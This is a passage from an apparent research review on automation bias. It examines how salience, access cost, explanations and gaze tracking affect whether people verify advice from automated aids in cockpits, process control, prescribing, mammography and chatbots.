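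In the following constructed example, an operator is recording the carbon dioxide level when the aid's message starts flashing (S = 4). The needle of the flow gauge has moved but is no brighter than before (S = 1). Both are 18 degrees away, so effort is 18/90 = 0.2, and expectancy is low for both (0.33). The gauge has high value (1) because it can refute the advice, while the message has moderate value (0.67). With a weight of 0.25 for salience and 1 for the other terms, the scores are:

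- Message: 0.25 × 4 − 0.2 + 0.33 + 0.67 = 1.80
- Gauge: 0.25 × 1 − 0.2 + 0.33 + 1 = 1.38

Because scores can exceed 1, each is divided by the total to give the probability that the operator looks at that source next. The gauge's probability is 1.38 / 3.18, or 43%, so the operator is more likely to look at the message next, even though it is less valuable.

| Display | Message score | Gauge score | Gauge's share of the next look |
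|---|---|---|---|
| Flashing message, dim gauge | 1.80 | 1.38 | 43% |
| Flashing message, flashing gauge | 1.80 | 2.13 | 54% |
| Steady message, dim gauge | 1.05 | 1.38 | 57% |

Either change alone puts the gauge ahead of the flashing message. The result also depends on the weights, because the flashing message ranks ahead of the dim gauge only if the salience weight is above about 0.11.

The example covers only the operator's next look. In MIDAS, an event stops being salient once the simulated operator has looked at it and detected it. After reading the bright message, the operator may therefore turn to the gauge, so the message only delays the check. The operator skips the check if they accept the advice at once, or if they look next at something else, such as the flashing radio-link icon, and then order the repair. A study should therefore report both the time to the first fixation on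 the gauge and the share of decisions made without one.

### How much of scanning salience explains

SEEV has predicted measured scanning well. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) report in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* that it accounted for more than 90% of the variance in how pilots divided their looking time among areas in three light-aircraft studies. The figure was 75% for the Boeing 747-400 pilots studied by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens.

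These results provide little evidence about the salience term on its own. A pilot can spend a lot of time looking at an instrument because it changes constantly and is needed to keep the aircraft level, even if it doesn't stand out. A model with good estimates of expectancy and value could therefore fit such data well even if its salience term were wrong.

Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, tried to separate salience from expectancy. They showed 33 students six dials like those in Senders's experiments. In half the trials, a gaze-contingent display hid everything outside a circle slightly larger than one dial. Students could still learn which pointers moved fast, but movement outside the circle could no longer attract their attention.

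With the restricted view, the slope of glance rate against bandwidth fell from 0.47 to 0.095, and the share of threshold crossings that students detected fell from 46.8% to 31.1%. Students glanced more often at fast-moving pointers with the full view, as in Eisma's earlier experiment, but pointer speed made almost no difference with the restricted view. Much of what Senders had attributed to learned expectations therefore seems to depend on movement that people notice in their peripheral vision.

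Expectancy still played a part, since students shifted their attention towards the faster dials over each one-minute video, even with the restricted view. They might have shifted it further with more practice, because the videos were short and each had a different layout. Besides removing salience, the restricted view kept students from reading dials in their peripheral vision. In a 1955 study that Eisma and colleagues describe, Senders found that people could almost perfectly distinguish pointer positions 45 degrees apart on a dial as far as 40 degrees from their line of sight. Some students with the full view may therefore have detected crossings on dials they were not looking at.

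### Noticing something unexpected

An operator who receives wrong advice after a long run of correct advice has to notice something unexpected. Wickens and colleagues extended SEEV to such cases in a model called N-SEEV (the N stands for noticing). A simulated eye scans the cockpit according to SEEV until an event appears, such as a warning light. The time the eye takes to reach the event depends on where it was looking and on the event's salience, expectancy and value. The researchers run the simulation 1,000 times and count the event as missed in a run if the eye takes longer than 7.5 seconds to reach it.

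At the model's rate of two fixations a second, the simulated eye makes 15 fixations in 7.5 seconds. Suppose, as a simplification, that each fixation has a 5% chance of landing on the event. The chance of missing it is then 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. If greater salience raises the chance per fixation to 10%, the chance of missing the event falls to 21%.

Wickens and colleagues first adjusted the model to fit an experiment by Nikolic, Orr and Sarter, in which people had to notice changes on a simulated mode display. The experiment varied clutter, layout and salience. The adjusted model's predictions correlated above 0.95 with both noticing times and miss rates, but the participants expected the changes, and a model should closely fit the data used to adjust it.

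A harder test used 25 flight-simulator studies of unexpected events, such as another aircraft on the runway. Across six conditions, predicted and observed miss rates had a correlation of 0.73, and every prediction was within 14 percentage points of the observed rate. With only six conditions, the correlation's 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.20 to 0.97. Wickens and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the 7.5-second limit partly because it gave the best correlation with the same data.

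The test's six conditions differed in where the event appeared, how surprising it was, and whether the pilot had a particular guidance display. The test did not vary salience, since the simulated event was the same grey circle in every run. It therefore supports the model's account of expectancy and location much more than its account of salience.

### Displays that draw attention away

The guidance display in that test, called a highway in the sky, shows the planned route as a three-dimensional path. Pilots using one missed 55% of highly surprising events outside the window, compared with 33% for pilots without one. This is some of the closest evidence that a compelling automated display draws attention away from other information. But Wickens and colleagues reproduced the effect in their model by raising the value and expectancy of the guidance display, not its salience. Pilots may watch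 the path because it keeps changing and shows them where to fly, so making it less colourful might not help them notice events outside.

The same 25 studies suggest that an automated display can also interfere with noticing an event in the same direction as the display. A head-up display projects flight information onto a transparent screen in front of the windscreen. Pilots missed 36% of unexpected outside events when using a head-up display and 27% when not. Eye tracking would do little to explain this difference, because a pilot whose gaze points at the runway may be reading the projected symbols, another possible case of looking without seeing. The true difference may be larger, since some of the pilots without a head-up display were using a highway-in-the-sky display.

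An aid that marks some items may reduce attention to those it leaves unmarked. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Frame and colleagues on military scenes. One aid highlighted every person and vehicle. The other highlighted fewer items, choosing the most relevant ones, including less obvious clues such as weapons and gas canisters. People identified the essential elements better with the selective aid. The first aid's many highlights may have drawn attention away from the weapons, but the selective aid also marked items that the first did not, which could explain the difference. A researcher could test whether highlights draw attention away by comparing how often people find the same unmarked weapon with and without highlights on the people and vehicles around it.

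### Highlighting what the operator has not looked at

Jei and colleagues tested a display that added cues based on eye tracking. Twenty-five students, most of them in military training programmes, commanded a simulated mission to protect a convoy with the help of three drones. When something important changed, such as the loss of a drone, the display added a warning message, a red status colour or a flashing box only if the student had not looked at the relevant area within three seconds.

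Each student completed one trial with the cues and one without, in an order that varied between students. Students scored higher with the cues on a combined measure of the convoy's condition, completion time and the reporting of late air strikes (p = .013). But this improvement appeared only among students who did the uncued trial first. Those who did the cued trial first scored similarly on both trials (p = .770).

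Jei and colleagues suggest that the cues may help people most once they know the task. The observed pattern also fits a simpler explanation, in which cues help beginners and experienced people equally and practice helps about as much as the cues do. Suppose cues and practice each add 10 points to a starting score of 60. Students who do the uncued trial first go from 60 to 80, because they have both benefits in the second trial. Students who start with the cues score 70 both times, because in the second trial they gain the practice but lose the cues.

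It is less clear how the cues helped. In interviews afterwards, 88% of the students said they had not noticed them. Students spent a median of 4.7 seconds looking at the message area with the cues and 6.1 seconds without them. The difference was not significant, but it was the opposite of what one would expect if the cues drew the eyes there. The cues also did not significantly change how soon students made their first decision after an interruption. Students did spend less time looking at the convoy's health bar with the cues, but this was one of 16 comparisons of specific gaze measures in specific areas, and it may only mean that the convoy was in less trouble.

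Total looking time is a poor test of a cue that appears only occasionally. A better measure would be how quickly students looked at each change, with the software marking when a cue would have appeared in the uncued trial. The warnings also put into words what students could otherwise have worked out from the map, so the study varied more than salience. Because the students never received wrong advice, the study provides no evidence about whether such cues help people reject it.

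### Contradictions that pilots feel

Contradicting evidence can come from outside a display. Ice on an aircraft's wings requires a different response from ice on its tail, and shaking in the airframe or the controls can help a pilot tell where the ice is. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision-Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested 27 pilots on 20 simulated approaches each. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display showing how to respond. The simulator moved to reproduce the shaking, and the aids' information was accurate 70% of the time.

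The pilots' stall rate was about 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. Inaccurate information was especially harmful when it came as a command or when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

Gaze records and click logs cannot show whether a pilot noticed the shaking or how the pilot interpreted it. A pilot who followed a wrong command may have missed the shaking, mistaken it for a sign of the other type of icing, or recognized it and trusted the aid anyway. As in the life-support experiments, a researcher could stop the simulator and ask the pilot where the shaking had come from. Researchers could also vary the salience of the cue by making the shaking stronger without changing its pattern. Sarter and Schroeder instead compared two kinds of advice, so their results do not show whether stronger shaking would have led more pilots to reject the wrong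 information.

### From noticing to rejecting wrong advice

No published experiment seems to have varied only how strongly the contradicting value stood out while keeping that value and the wrong advice the same. The salience part of Parasuraman and Manzey's conjecture still lacks a direct test after sixteen years. There is reasonable evidence that conspicuous changes attract looks, but the Boeing 747-400 study showed that looking doesn't guarantee the right decision.

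The closest evidence on decisions comes from studies of transparency, which means making it easier to see what an automated system is doing and why. Wickens reports in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias* that transparency reduced the harm from automation failures in 12 of 15 studies and increased it in none. But transparency here includes training, explanations and statements of reliability as well as displays of raw data. The results therefore suggest that giving people more information can help, but they don't show that making the same information more conspicuous would.

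A direct test should measure both how many participants look at the contradicting reading and how many reject the advice, because salience may affect the two by different amounts. Suppose a flashing border raises the share who look from 60% to 80%. If 70% of those who look reject the advice, and nobody rejects it without looking, correct rejections rise from 42% to 56% of participants. But participants who look only because of the flashing may read less carefully than those who meant to check. If only 35% of them reject the advice, correct rejections rise to 49%.

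A study with one wrong diagnosis per person needs about 82 people per group to detect the increase in looking, according to the sample-size formula given earlier. It needs about 199 per group to detect a rise in rejections from 42% to 56%, and about 793 to detect a rise from 42% to 49%. A study with 80 people per group could therefore find that salience increases looking and still be far too small to show whether it reduces commission errors.

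The effect may also fade as participants learn that the border flashes at every alarm and that the reading nearly always agrees with the aid, so the researcher should report looking separately for each block. The researcher could make the flashing rarer by using Jei and colleagues' rule, which highlights the reading only if the participant has not looked at it within three seconds. The rule would have to apply whether or not the reading agreed with the advice, so that participants still had to read the value to know whether it did.

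## How the cost of a check changes checking

A flashing border can draw an operator's eyes to a reading that is already on the screen, but not to one hidden in a menu. The 2010 conjecture also covered a reading's access cost, which is the effort of obtaining and interpreting it. In MIDAS, SEEV's effort term covers only the effort of moving the eyes.

### The parts of access cost

To test a diagnosis, an operator may have to find the readings, open them, wait for the values and combine what they show. For some faults the operator also has to intervene in the system, for example by closing a valve and watching how the pressure responds. A researcher can make each of these steps cheap or expensive without changing the evidence itself, as in this constructed example:

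| Part of the cost | Cheap version | Expensive version |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Readings grouped by subsystem | The same readings in one unsorted menu |
| Opening | One click | Three clicks |
| Waiting | The value appears at once | The value appears after four seconds |
| Combining | Tank level and flow stay open together | One closes before the other opens |
| Intervening | One button runs the test and displays the response | The operator sets the valve by hand and watches |

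The researcher should change one row at a time and keep the values, the labels and the time each reading stays open the same. Even then, participants learn where everything is in an unsorted menu, so the extra effort of finding a reading shrinks during the session unless the order keeps changing. A four-second wait is little burden if the operator can do something useful in the meantime. Closing one reading before the next opens makes the check less accurate as well as more demanding. The researcher can measure the loss of accuracy by telling some trained participants to check everything and counting how many errors they catch with each version.

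Verification time is a misleading outcome in a study that varies how long a check takes. Suppose 90% of operators make a check that takes four seconds, but only 60% make it when it takes eight. The average time spent checking, across all operators, rises from 3.6 to 4.8 seconds even though fewer people check. The share of necessary sources opened avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how long each check takes once an operator makes it.

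### Harder faults in the life-support simulation

In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the effort needed for a complete check depended on the fault. The simplest diagnoses took two readings to test, the middle group took three or four, and the hardest took two readings and two control actions. While the aid was right, participants completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults, 93.1% for the middle group and 91.1% for the hardest.

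If participants were equally likely to skip every step, a longer list would not lower these percentages, so they must have become more likely to skip any given step. The share of diagnoses they tested incompletely probably rose even faster. If each incomplete test missed just one step, participants did not fully test about 5% of the simplest diagnoses (2 × 2.4%) and 36% of the hardest (4 × 8.9%). If each incomplete test of the hardest diagnoses missed two steps, the second figure would be 18%.

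The version of the aid mattered only for the hardest faults. Participants whose aid carried out the repair itself completed significantly fewer steps than those in the other two aided groups. Most of them opened the necessary readings but tended to leave out the control actions. Manzey and colleagues note that this group never had to control the system by hand after ordering a repair, and suggest that the habit carried over to checking.

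The effort of checking could also explain the difference. The other groups had to control the affected subsystem by hand during the repair anyway, so starting a little earlier to test the diagnosis may have added little work. The difference may also come partly from the log, where tests look the same as routine control actions. A separate button that only runs the test would make the effort the same for every group and identify tests in the log.

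The experiment does not separate the effect of the time a check takes from the effect of complexity, because the hardest faults also required more knowledge and memory. A participant may skip a control action because it takes too long or because they have forgotten that it is necessary. To separate these explanations, a researcher could give everyone the same hard fault and let half of them carry out each control action with one click, while the other half use a menu.

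### Alarms that people can check

The earnings people give up by checking are clearer when checking competes with other paid work. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) had students run a simulated chemical plant. An automated system judged the quality of 100 containers per block, showing a red light for a bad one and a green light for a good one. Participants earned two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one. They also earned 1.5 points for each correct chemical order, which required mental arithmetic. Their pay depended partly on their points.

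In each experiment, the share of alarms that were genuine was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants experienced this rate in practice and then saw the exact figures. The experiments differed in whether participants could check an alarm and what a check cost them:

| Experiment | Time per check | Other work | Response to alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (56 people) | No check possible | Orders | Where at most half of alarms were genuine, 16 of 35 people ignored at least 90% of them |
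| 2 (80 people) | About 8 seconds | Orders | Most people checked most alarms, except where 90% were genuine |
| 3 (60 people) | About 14 seconds | Orders | Slightly less checking than in experiment 2 |
| 4 (60 people) | About 8 seconds | Orders and a coolant task | Clearly less checking than in experiment 2 |

Making a check possible had a much larger effect than changing how long it took. In the second experiment, nobody in the groups where 10% or 30% of alarms were genuine ignored 90% or more of the alarms. Adding six seconds to the check then reduced checking only a little. By partial eta squared, a standard measure of effect size, the longer check accounted for about 3% of the variation in how often people checked alarms, and the extra task accounted for about 13%.

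These comparisons span separate experiments, so differences between the participants may partly explain the results. The third experiment also lengthened the check by adding a second reading, so people had more to interpret as well as more to do. In the second experiment, the reading appeared after a two-second delay. Extending that delay to eight seconds would have made the check take 14 seconds without changing the evidence, and randomly assigning people to the two delays would have made the comparison much cleaner.

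### Whether people check as a rational checker would

The points let us apply the earlier rule that a check is worthwhile when its expected benefit exceeds its cost. A check always revealed whether the alarm was genuine, and a right decision scored four points more than a wrong one. If 10% or 90% of alarms are genuine, the best guess without checking is wrong 10% of the time, so the expected benefit of a check is 0.4 points. The benefit is 1.2 points if 30% or 70% are genuine, and 2 points if half are.

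The cost of a check is harder to work out. In the first experiment, participants in the groups where at most half of the alarms were genuine placed about 75 orders in a 13-minute block, which earned them 0.14 points a second. At that rate, an eight-second check loses about 1.15 points and a 14-second check about 2 points. The shorter check clearly gains more points than it loses only when half of the alarms are genuine, and the longer one never clearly does. A participant who wanted as many points as possible should therefore have checked much less in the third experiment than in the second. On this estimate, participants checked far too much and hardly responded to the change in cost.

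The number of orders people actually placed suggests a much smaller loss per check. In the second experiment, the same three groups placed about 14 fewer orders per block than in the first experiment, which lost them 21 points. The system's hit and false-alarm rates imply that they saw between 42 and 53 alarms per block. If they made about 45 checks, they lost roughly half a point per check. Participants in the third experiment placed 59.0 orders on average, almost the same as the 58.8 in the first block of the second experiment, although each check took six seconds longer. Perhaps the containers waited while a check was open, so that longer checks lengthened the session instead of reducing the number of orders.

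If a check cost half a point, it was worthwhile when 30% to 70% of alarms were genuine, and nearly broke even at 10% and 90%. Most of the checking and the weak response to the longer check would then have been reasonable. The experiment therefore provides less evidence that people ignore cost than the times of 8 and 14 seconds suggest. A new study could avoid this problem by deducting a stated number of points for every check.

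The response to the extra task is also consistent with rational behavior. Participants in the fourth experiment earned about 163 points per block from their other work, compared with about 88 in the first block of the second experiment. The check still took eight seconds, but participants could earn more points from their other work in that time.

People treated the two kinds of mistake differently, however. A check is worth the same 0.4 points whether 10% or 90% of alarms are genuine. Yet in the second experiment, the 10% group checked almost every alarm, while the 90% group followed most alarms without checking. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people would rather respond to a false alarm than ignore a genuine one, even when they would lose the same number of points for either. The story about a chemical plant may have encouraged this. But the 90% group also saw about 73 alarms per 100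 containers, compared with 42 in the 10% group, so checking every alarm would have left them less time for other work.

In the 90% group, four or five of the 16 people followed nearly every alarm. The rest followed between 23% and 82% of alarms directly and checked others. If every check took the same effort and brought the same benefit, a rational person would check either every alarm or none. But the effort may vary, since an alarm that arrives in the middle of a calculation is harder to check than one that arrives between orders. A researcher could help test this by using the log to compare checks at those two moments.

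### One difficult check or several tasks

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies, six of them from health care. They found that automation bias occurred even when people had only one task, typically a diagnosis, if it was complicated to verify that the aid was right. A difficult check may therefore have much the same effect as the competing tasks in the fourth experiment. The evidence is indirect, because the studies differed in many other ways and few of them tested whether errors were significantly more common with the aid than without it.

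In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) then varied complexity within a single experiment. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe lists of medicines for fictional patients. One medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios, the software failed to flag the dangerous medicine and gave a false alert about a safe one. Leaving out the safe medicine because of the alert counted as a commission error. The alert offered direct access to a drug reference, and the experimenters had told students that alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check.

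Simple scenarios had three medicines and six pieces of information in total, and complex ones had eight medicines and 17 pieces in total. Students made commission errors in 69% of the simple scenarios with false alerts and 64% of the complex ones, which was not a significant difference. Interrupting them with a dose calculation while they were reading a reference did not significantly change their error rate either.

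*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) uses the log of opened references to show how students coped with the extra material. They opened the reference for the falsely flagged medicine in 53% of the simple scenarios and 44% of the complex ones, again not a significant difference. But when they used references at all, they spent 33.6% of their time on them in simple scenarios and 19.5% in complex ones.

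Given median times of 165 and 325 seconds per scenario, these shares imply that students read for about 55 seconds in a simple scenario and 63 in a complex one, or roughly 18 and 8 seconds per medicine on the list. The calculation is rough because it mixes medians and averages, but it suggests that students spent about a minute reading in each scenario, however many medicines it contained. Recording only whether they opened the relevant reference would not have shown this.

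Complexity may have had little effect on commission errors because it hardly changed how much work it took to discover that an alert was wrong. In both kinds of scenario, students needed only one reference to discover this, although the complex scenarios gave them more facts about the patient to compare with that reference.

The experiment also shows that people can check much less often even when checking takes the same effort. Without alerts, students opened the reference for the dangerous medicine in 47% of scenarios. When the software was on but failed to flag that medicine, they opened it in only 15%, although it was just as easy to reach. Students may have assumed that no alert meant there was nothing to find, or the false alert may have drawn their attention to the wrong medicine.

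### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Besides moving a source closer, a designer can make it easier to interpret. Suppose an aid displays "blocked valve, because flow is low and the tank level is steady". The operator can compare the two statements with two gauges, without having to remember which readings distinguish a blocked valve from a leak. An explanation that only restates the diagnosis in more words would not make checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) studied explanations that make an AI system's advice easier to check.

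Operators may also read the explanation instead of the gauges, and the explanation can be as wrong as the advice. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from earlier research. Making verification more worthwhile can reduce overreliance, but explanations can also make people accept more recommendations, both right and wrong. Researchers who test an explanation should therefore record whether people who read it then open the raw data.

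A pilot study by Zheng and colleagues hints that the location of contradicting evidence affects whether people catch an error. Twenty-one people each read AI answers to everyday problems, such as choosing an apartment. One answer broke a requirement stated in the task description, and another contradicted a source that people could consult through a "Sources" badge. Six people caught the broken requirement, but only one caught the contradiction with the source. The difference could be due to chance, since an exact test gives a p-value of 0.06 if the person who caught the contradiction also caught the broken requirement, and 0.13 if not. The two errors also differed in kind, so a better test would use the same error for everyone and print the contradicting sentence from the source beside the answer for half of them.

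The main experiment, with 180 people, kept the effort of checking constant. Every error was a broken requirement that participants could find by comparing the answer with the task description. Half the participants first answered two questions from the AI about their preferences. They then spent less time reviewing the answers than the other half and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones, although their general trust in the AI was no higher. An explanation might have a similar effect if it makes people feel that the system has understood the problem, and this could cancel out the benefit of making answers easier to check.

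Making evidence easier to trace does not help an operator find evidence the system failed to retrieve. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that shows food scientists the facts behind a chatbot's answer before the answer itself, and links those facts to excerpts from research papers. Six people with food-science experience used it to trace discrepancies between answers and evidence, but they could not verify information that was missing from both the retrieved facts and their own knowledge. To check such information, an operator would have to look outside the system.

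### Whether cheaper checks prevent errors

In the alarm experiments, a check always revealed the truth, so more checking was almost certain to help. When only 10% of alarms were genuine, people in the second experiment made the right decision about 98% of them, compared with the 90% they would have got right by ignoring every alarm. When 90% were genuine, they were right 87% of the time, slightly less than the 90% they would have achieved by following every alarm. They had only five seconds to respond, so some alarms probably expired while they were busy.

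In the prescribing experiment, checking was much less reliable. Students made commission errors after 46% of the false alerts for which they had opened the relevant reference, and after 83% when they had not. If opening the reference caused this whole difference, and an easier check led everyone to open it, commission errors would fall from 65% to 46%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because students who opened the reference unprompted may also have been more careful or known more about medicines.

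Some of the remaining errors may have come from reading the references too little. Among students who used references in scenarios with false alerts, those who avoided commission errors spent 29.7% of their time reading them, compared with 23.6% for those who made such errors. The references were already easy to open from the alert, so most of the remaining effort was in reading them and applying them to the patient. Showing only the relevant sentence might therefore help more than saving another click.

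Overriding an alert also took extra effort, because students had to give a reason, whereas they could obey it by just removing the medicine. Some may have read the reference, doubted the alert and still removed the medicine because that was easier or seemed safer. The researcher could test this by requiring a reason for both choices, or for neither.

Researchers can estimate how much extra checks help by randomly assigning the effort a check takes. Suppose half the students see the reference as soon as they click on the alert, while the others have to search for it. In the first group, 80% open the reference and 59% make a commission error, compared with 50% and 65% in the second. Easier access therefore increases checking by 30 percentage points and reduces errors by 6 points. Dividing 6 by 30 suggests that opening the reference prevents an error for about one in five of the students who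 open it only because it is easy to reach.

Random assignment keeps careful students from distorting this estimate, but the division is valid only if the easier check affects errors solely by getting more students to open the reference. If it also gives students more time to read, part of the improvement comes from those who would have opened the reference anyway. The researcher should log reading time in both groups, and could fix how long the reference stays open in total.

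## Adapting the methods to images, generated text and ranked lists

In the life-support simulation, each reading has its own place on the screen, and the researcher can list in advance which readings settle a diagnosis. With images, generated text and ranked lists, the evidence is harder to separate or list. Software that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray puts its advice on top of the evidence. The evidence against a chatbot's answer may be on a website that the researcher has never seen. A recruiter with a ranked list of 200 applicants has no small set of necessary sources to check and no time to open every application.

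### Medical images

A radiologist who reads a mammogram with AI marks has to check each mark by examining the tissue under it and the same spot in the other view of the breast. They also have to search the rest of the mammogram for cancers the AI left unmarked. Recalling a patient because of a false mark is a commission error, and missing an unmarked cancer is an omission error.

Researchers classified missed cancers by gaze long before current AI. Harold Kundel and colleagues found that radiologists sometimes look straight at a cancer and still do not report it. A miss is now called a search error if the radiologist never fixated the cancer, a recognition error if they fixated it only briefly, and a decision error if they looked repeatedly or for longer. These three errors roughly match not looking, looking without seeing, and overruling, although a long look may also mean that the radiologist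 was puzzled. About 70% of the lesions that radiologists miss on mammograms attract their gaze, so a study that measures only where they searched will leave most misses unexplained.

Radiologists often used earlier computer-aided detection software as a second reader, searching the image themselves before they saw any marks. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* reports that research on how this affected accuracy and reading time was inconsistent. Gaze data can help separate Alberdi and colleagues' two explanations for missed cancers, that readers search less or that they demand stronger evidence. Readers who search less should look at the missed cancers less often, but demanding stronger evidence need not reduce how often they look.

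*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the recent gaze studies described here. Twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women with and without AI. Half the women had breast cancer. The AI gave each suspicious region a score from 1 to 100.

| Average | Without AI | With AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
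| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | < .001 |
| Cancers detected | 81.7% | 87.2% | .06 |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 89.0% | 91.1% | .46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | .33 |
| Share of breast area near a fixation | 11.1% | 9.5% | .004 |
| Fixation time on the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | .006 |
| Time to first fixation on the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | .13 |

The area under the curve is the chance that a radiologist rates a random case with cancer as more suspicious than a random case without it. "Near" means within 2.5 degrees of a fixation, which is 2.8 cm at a viewing distance of 65 cm.

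Radiologists did not look at lesions any sooner with the AI. The researchers suggest that the radiologists may have started with their usual search (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). The radiologists then spent an extra second on the lesion and covered less of the breast, which Gommers and colleagues describe as a more efficient search.

That description fits the images on which the AI was right. The longer looks at lesions are very weak evidence of how radiologists examined areas that the AI left unmarked, because the average combines all 75 cancers. Suppose the AI marked 70 of them, and radiologists looked at those for 1.2 seconds longer but at the other five for 1.8 seconds less. The average would still rise by (70 × 1.2 − 5 × 1.8) / 75 = 1 second.

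The coverage figures are hard to interpret too. Even without AI, 89% of the breast area was not near any fixation, so coverage can't be the share of the breast that a radiologist examined. Some of the search must have relied on peripheral vision, which eye tracking does not record. AI also does not always reduce coverage. In the pilot study of chest X-rays that reviewed the earlier software, boxes around suspected lesions led readers to find lesions sooner and look at them longer, but readers also covered more of the lungs and took longer overall. This may be because boxes prompt a different search from scores, or because of the task or the small number of readers.

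### When the AI misses a cancer

To learn how AI affects readers' search of unmarked areas, researchers have to include cancers that the AI misses and analyse them separately. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automation bias in action* with ten experienced readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI, then the same cases with AI six weeks later. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 cases without cancer.

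Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found ten (71%) without AI and five or six (39%) with it. Everyone did the unaided round first, so something other than the AI may have changed in the six weeks between rounds, but any memory of the cases should have helped in the later round.

Readers made 0.44 fixations a second on these cases with AI and 0.47 without it (p = .03). Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib and colleagues' interpretation that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area. But a 6% fall in the fixation rate seems too small to explain the loss of almost half the detections.

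The fixation rate also appears to leave out most of the time people spent looking. People usually make two or three fixations a second, but the rate here was 0.47. If fixations lasted about 0.56 seconds, as in the unaided readings of the falsely marked cases, they would fill only about a quarter of the time. The tracker may have lost data, or the analysis may have included only some fixations.

A better analysis would outline each of the 14 missed cancers and count search, recognition and decision errors with and without AI. If the additional misses were mostly search errors, readers would need help searching unmarked areas. If readers looked at the cancers as long as they did without AI but no longer reported them, they probably treated the lack of a mark as evidence that the tissue was normal, and telling them to search more thoroughly would not help much.

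Including more images that the AI correctly leaves unmarked would also help. A reader can't tell these from images on which the AI missed the only cancer and marked nothing else, so if a lack of marks makes readers search less, they should search less on both. Taib and colleagues had only six cancer-free cases that the AI judged correctly, too few for a good comparison.

Unexpectedly, readers did better with AI on the cancer-free cases that it wrongly marked, correctly clearing a median of 39% with AI and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report from a radiology news site, shows one of these images. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did so with AI, although the AI displayed three marks. The marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and readers may have found such low scores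 reassuring. If so, a researcher who counts every mark on healthy tissue as wrong advice would misclassify marks that readers took as reassurance. It is safer to ask some readers beforehand what advice they would take from a score of 35.

### Separating the mark from the tissue

When a mark lies on the tissue, a fixation there can mean that the reader is looking at the advice or checking it. Making the mark smaller does not help, because the tracker cannot distinguish a fixation on the mark from one on tissue a few millimetres away. The researcher can instead let the reader switch the marks on and off.

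Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues (2024), in *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, recorded dentists using such a switch as they looked for tooth decay on X-rays. On average, the dentists first turned on the AI 44% of the way through viewing an image, and had it on for 24% of their viewing time. The study was about usability, but its records could also show checking. Until a dentist first turns on the AI, they are searching unaided. If they later turn the marks off and look at a tooth the AI had marked, that is good evidence of a check, because only the tooth is visible.

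The software also listed its findings beside the X-ray. The dentists' gaze moved from this list to the image 912 times and back 896 times. When advice is in a list and the marks on the image are off, the tracker can detect checking as an eye movement between the list and the image.

However, a switch changes the task. Dentists who begin without marks have already formed an opinion when they see the advice, unlike readers whose software shows its marks at once. According to the Radiological Society of North America, Gommers and colleagues are studying whether AI information should appear as soon as a case opens or only on request. If the timing changes the results, researchers should not use a switch to study systems that show their marks immediately.

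### Generated text

Researchers who study chatbots often record only whether people accept a wrong answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies. Nearly all measured reliance, but only six examined verification, according to the classification in the paper's table. The paper also distinguishes trying to verify an answer from succeeding.

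Suppose a chatbot tells a shop employee that customers can return opened headphones within 30 days, and links to the shop's policy. The policy begins with a general limit of 30 days, but a paragraph further down sets a limit of 14 days for opened headphones. An employee who follows the link and reads only the beginning has tried to verify the answer and found false confirmation. The researcher therefore needs a record of several steps:

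| Step | Record | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the policy | Link clicks, web addresses | Whether the employee read any of it |
| Reaching the relevant paragraph | Scroll position | Whether they looked at it |
| Reading the paragraph | Gaze on the paragraph | Whether they understood it |
| Changing the answer | Drafts saved before and after | Whether the paragraph caused the change |

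An eye tracker with an error of 0.5 degrees can usually show which paragraph an employee is reading, but not which line. The area of interest has to move with the paragraph as the employee scrolls. The minimum dwell has to be much longer than for a gauge. At four words a second, a 40-word paragraph takes ten seconds to read, although someone looking for a number may spot "14 days" in one or two.

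Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, captured several of these steps with eye tracking and screen recordings. They asked 96 students to solve a problem about the after-sales rules of online shops and told them all to check relevant claims. The students used ChatGPT, a search engine or both, with 32 in each group.

| | ChatGPT only | Search only | Both |
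|---|---|---|---|
| Share of looking time spent on source information | 11.8% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Students who tried to compare sources | 8 | 22 | 25 |
| Students who revised their answer | 10 | 19 | 25 |
| Students who copied AI output directly | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Average score on a similar second task | 77.0 | 81.7 | 87.0 |

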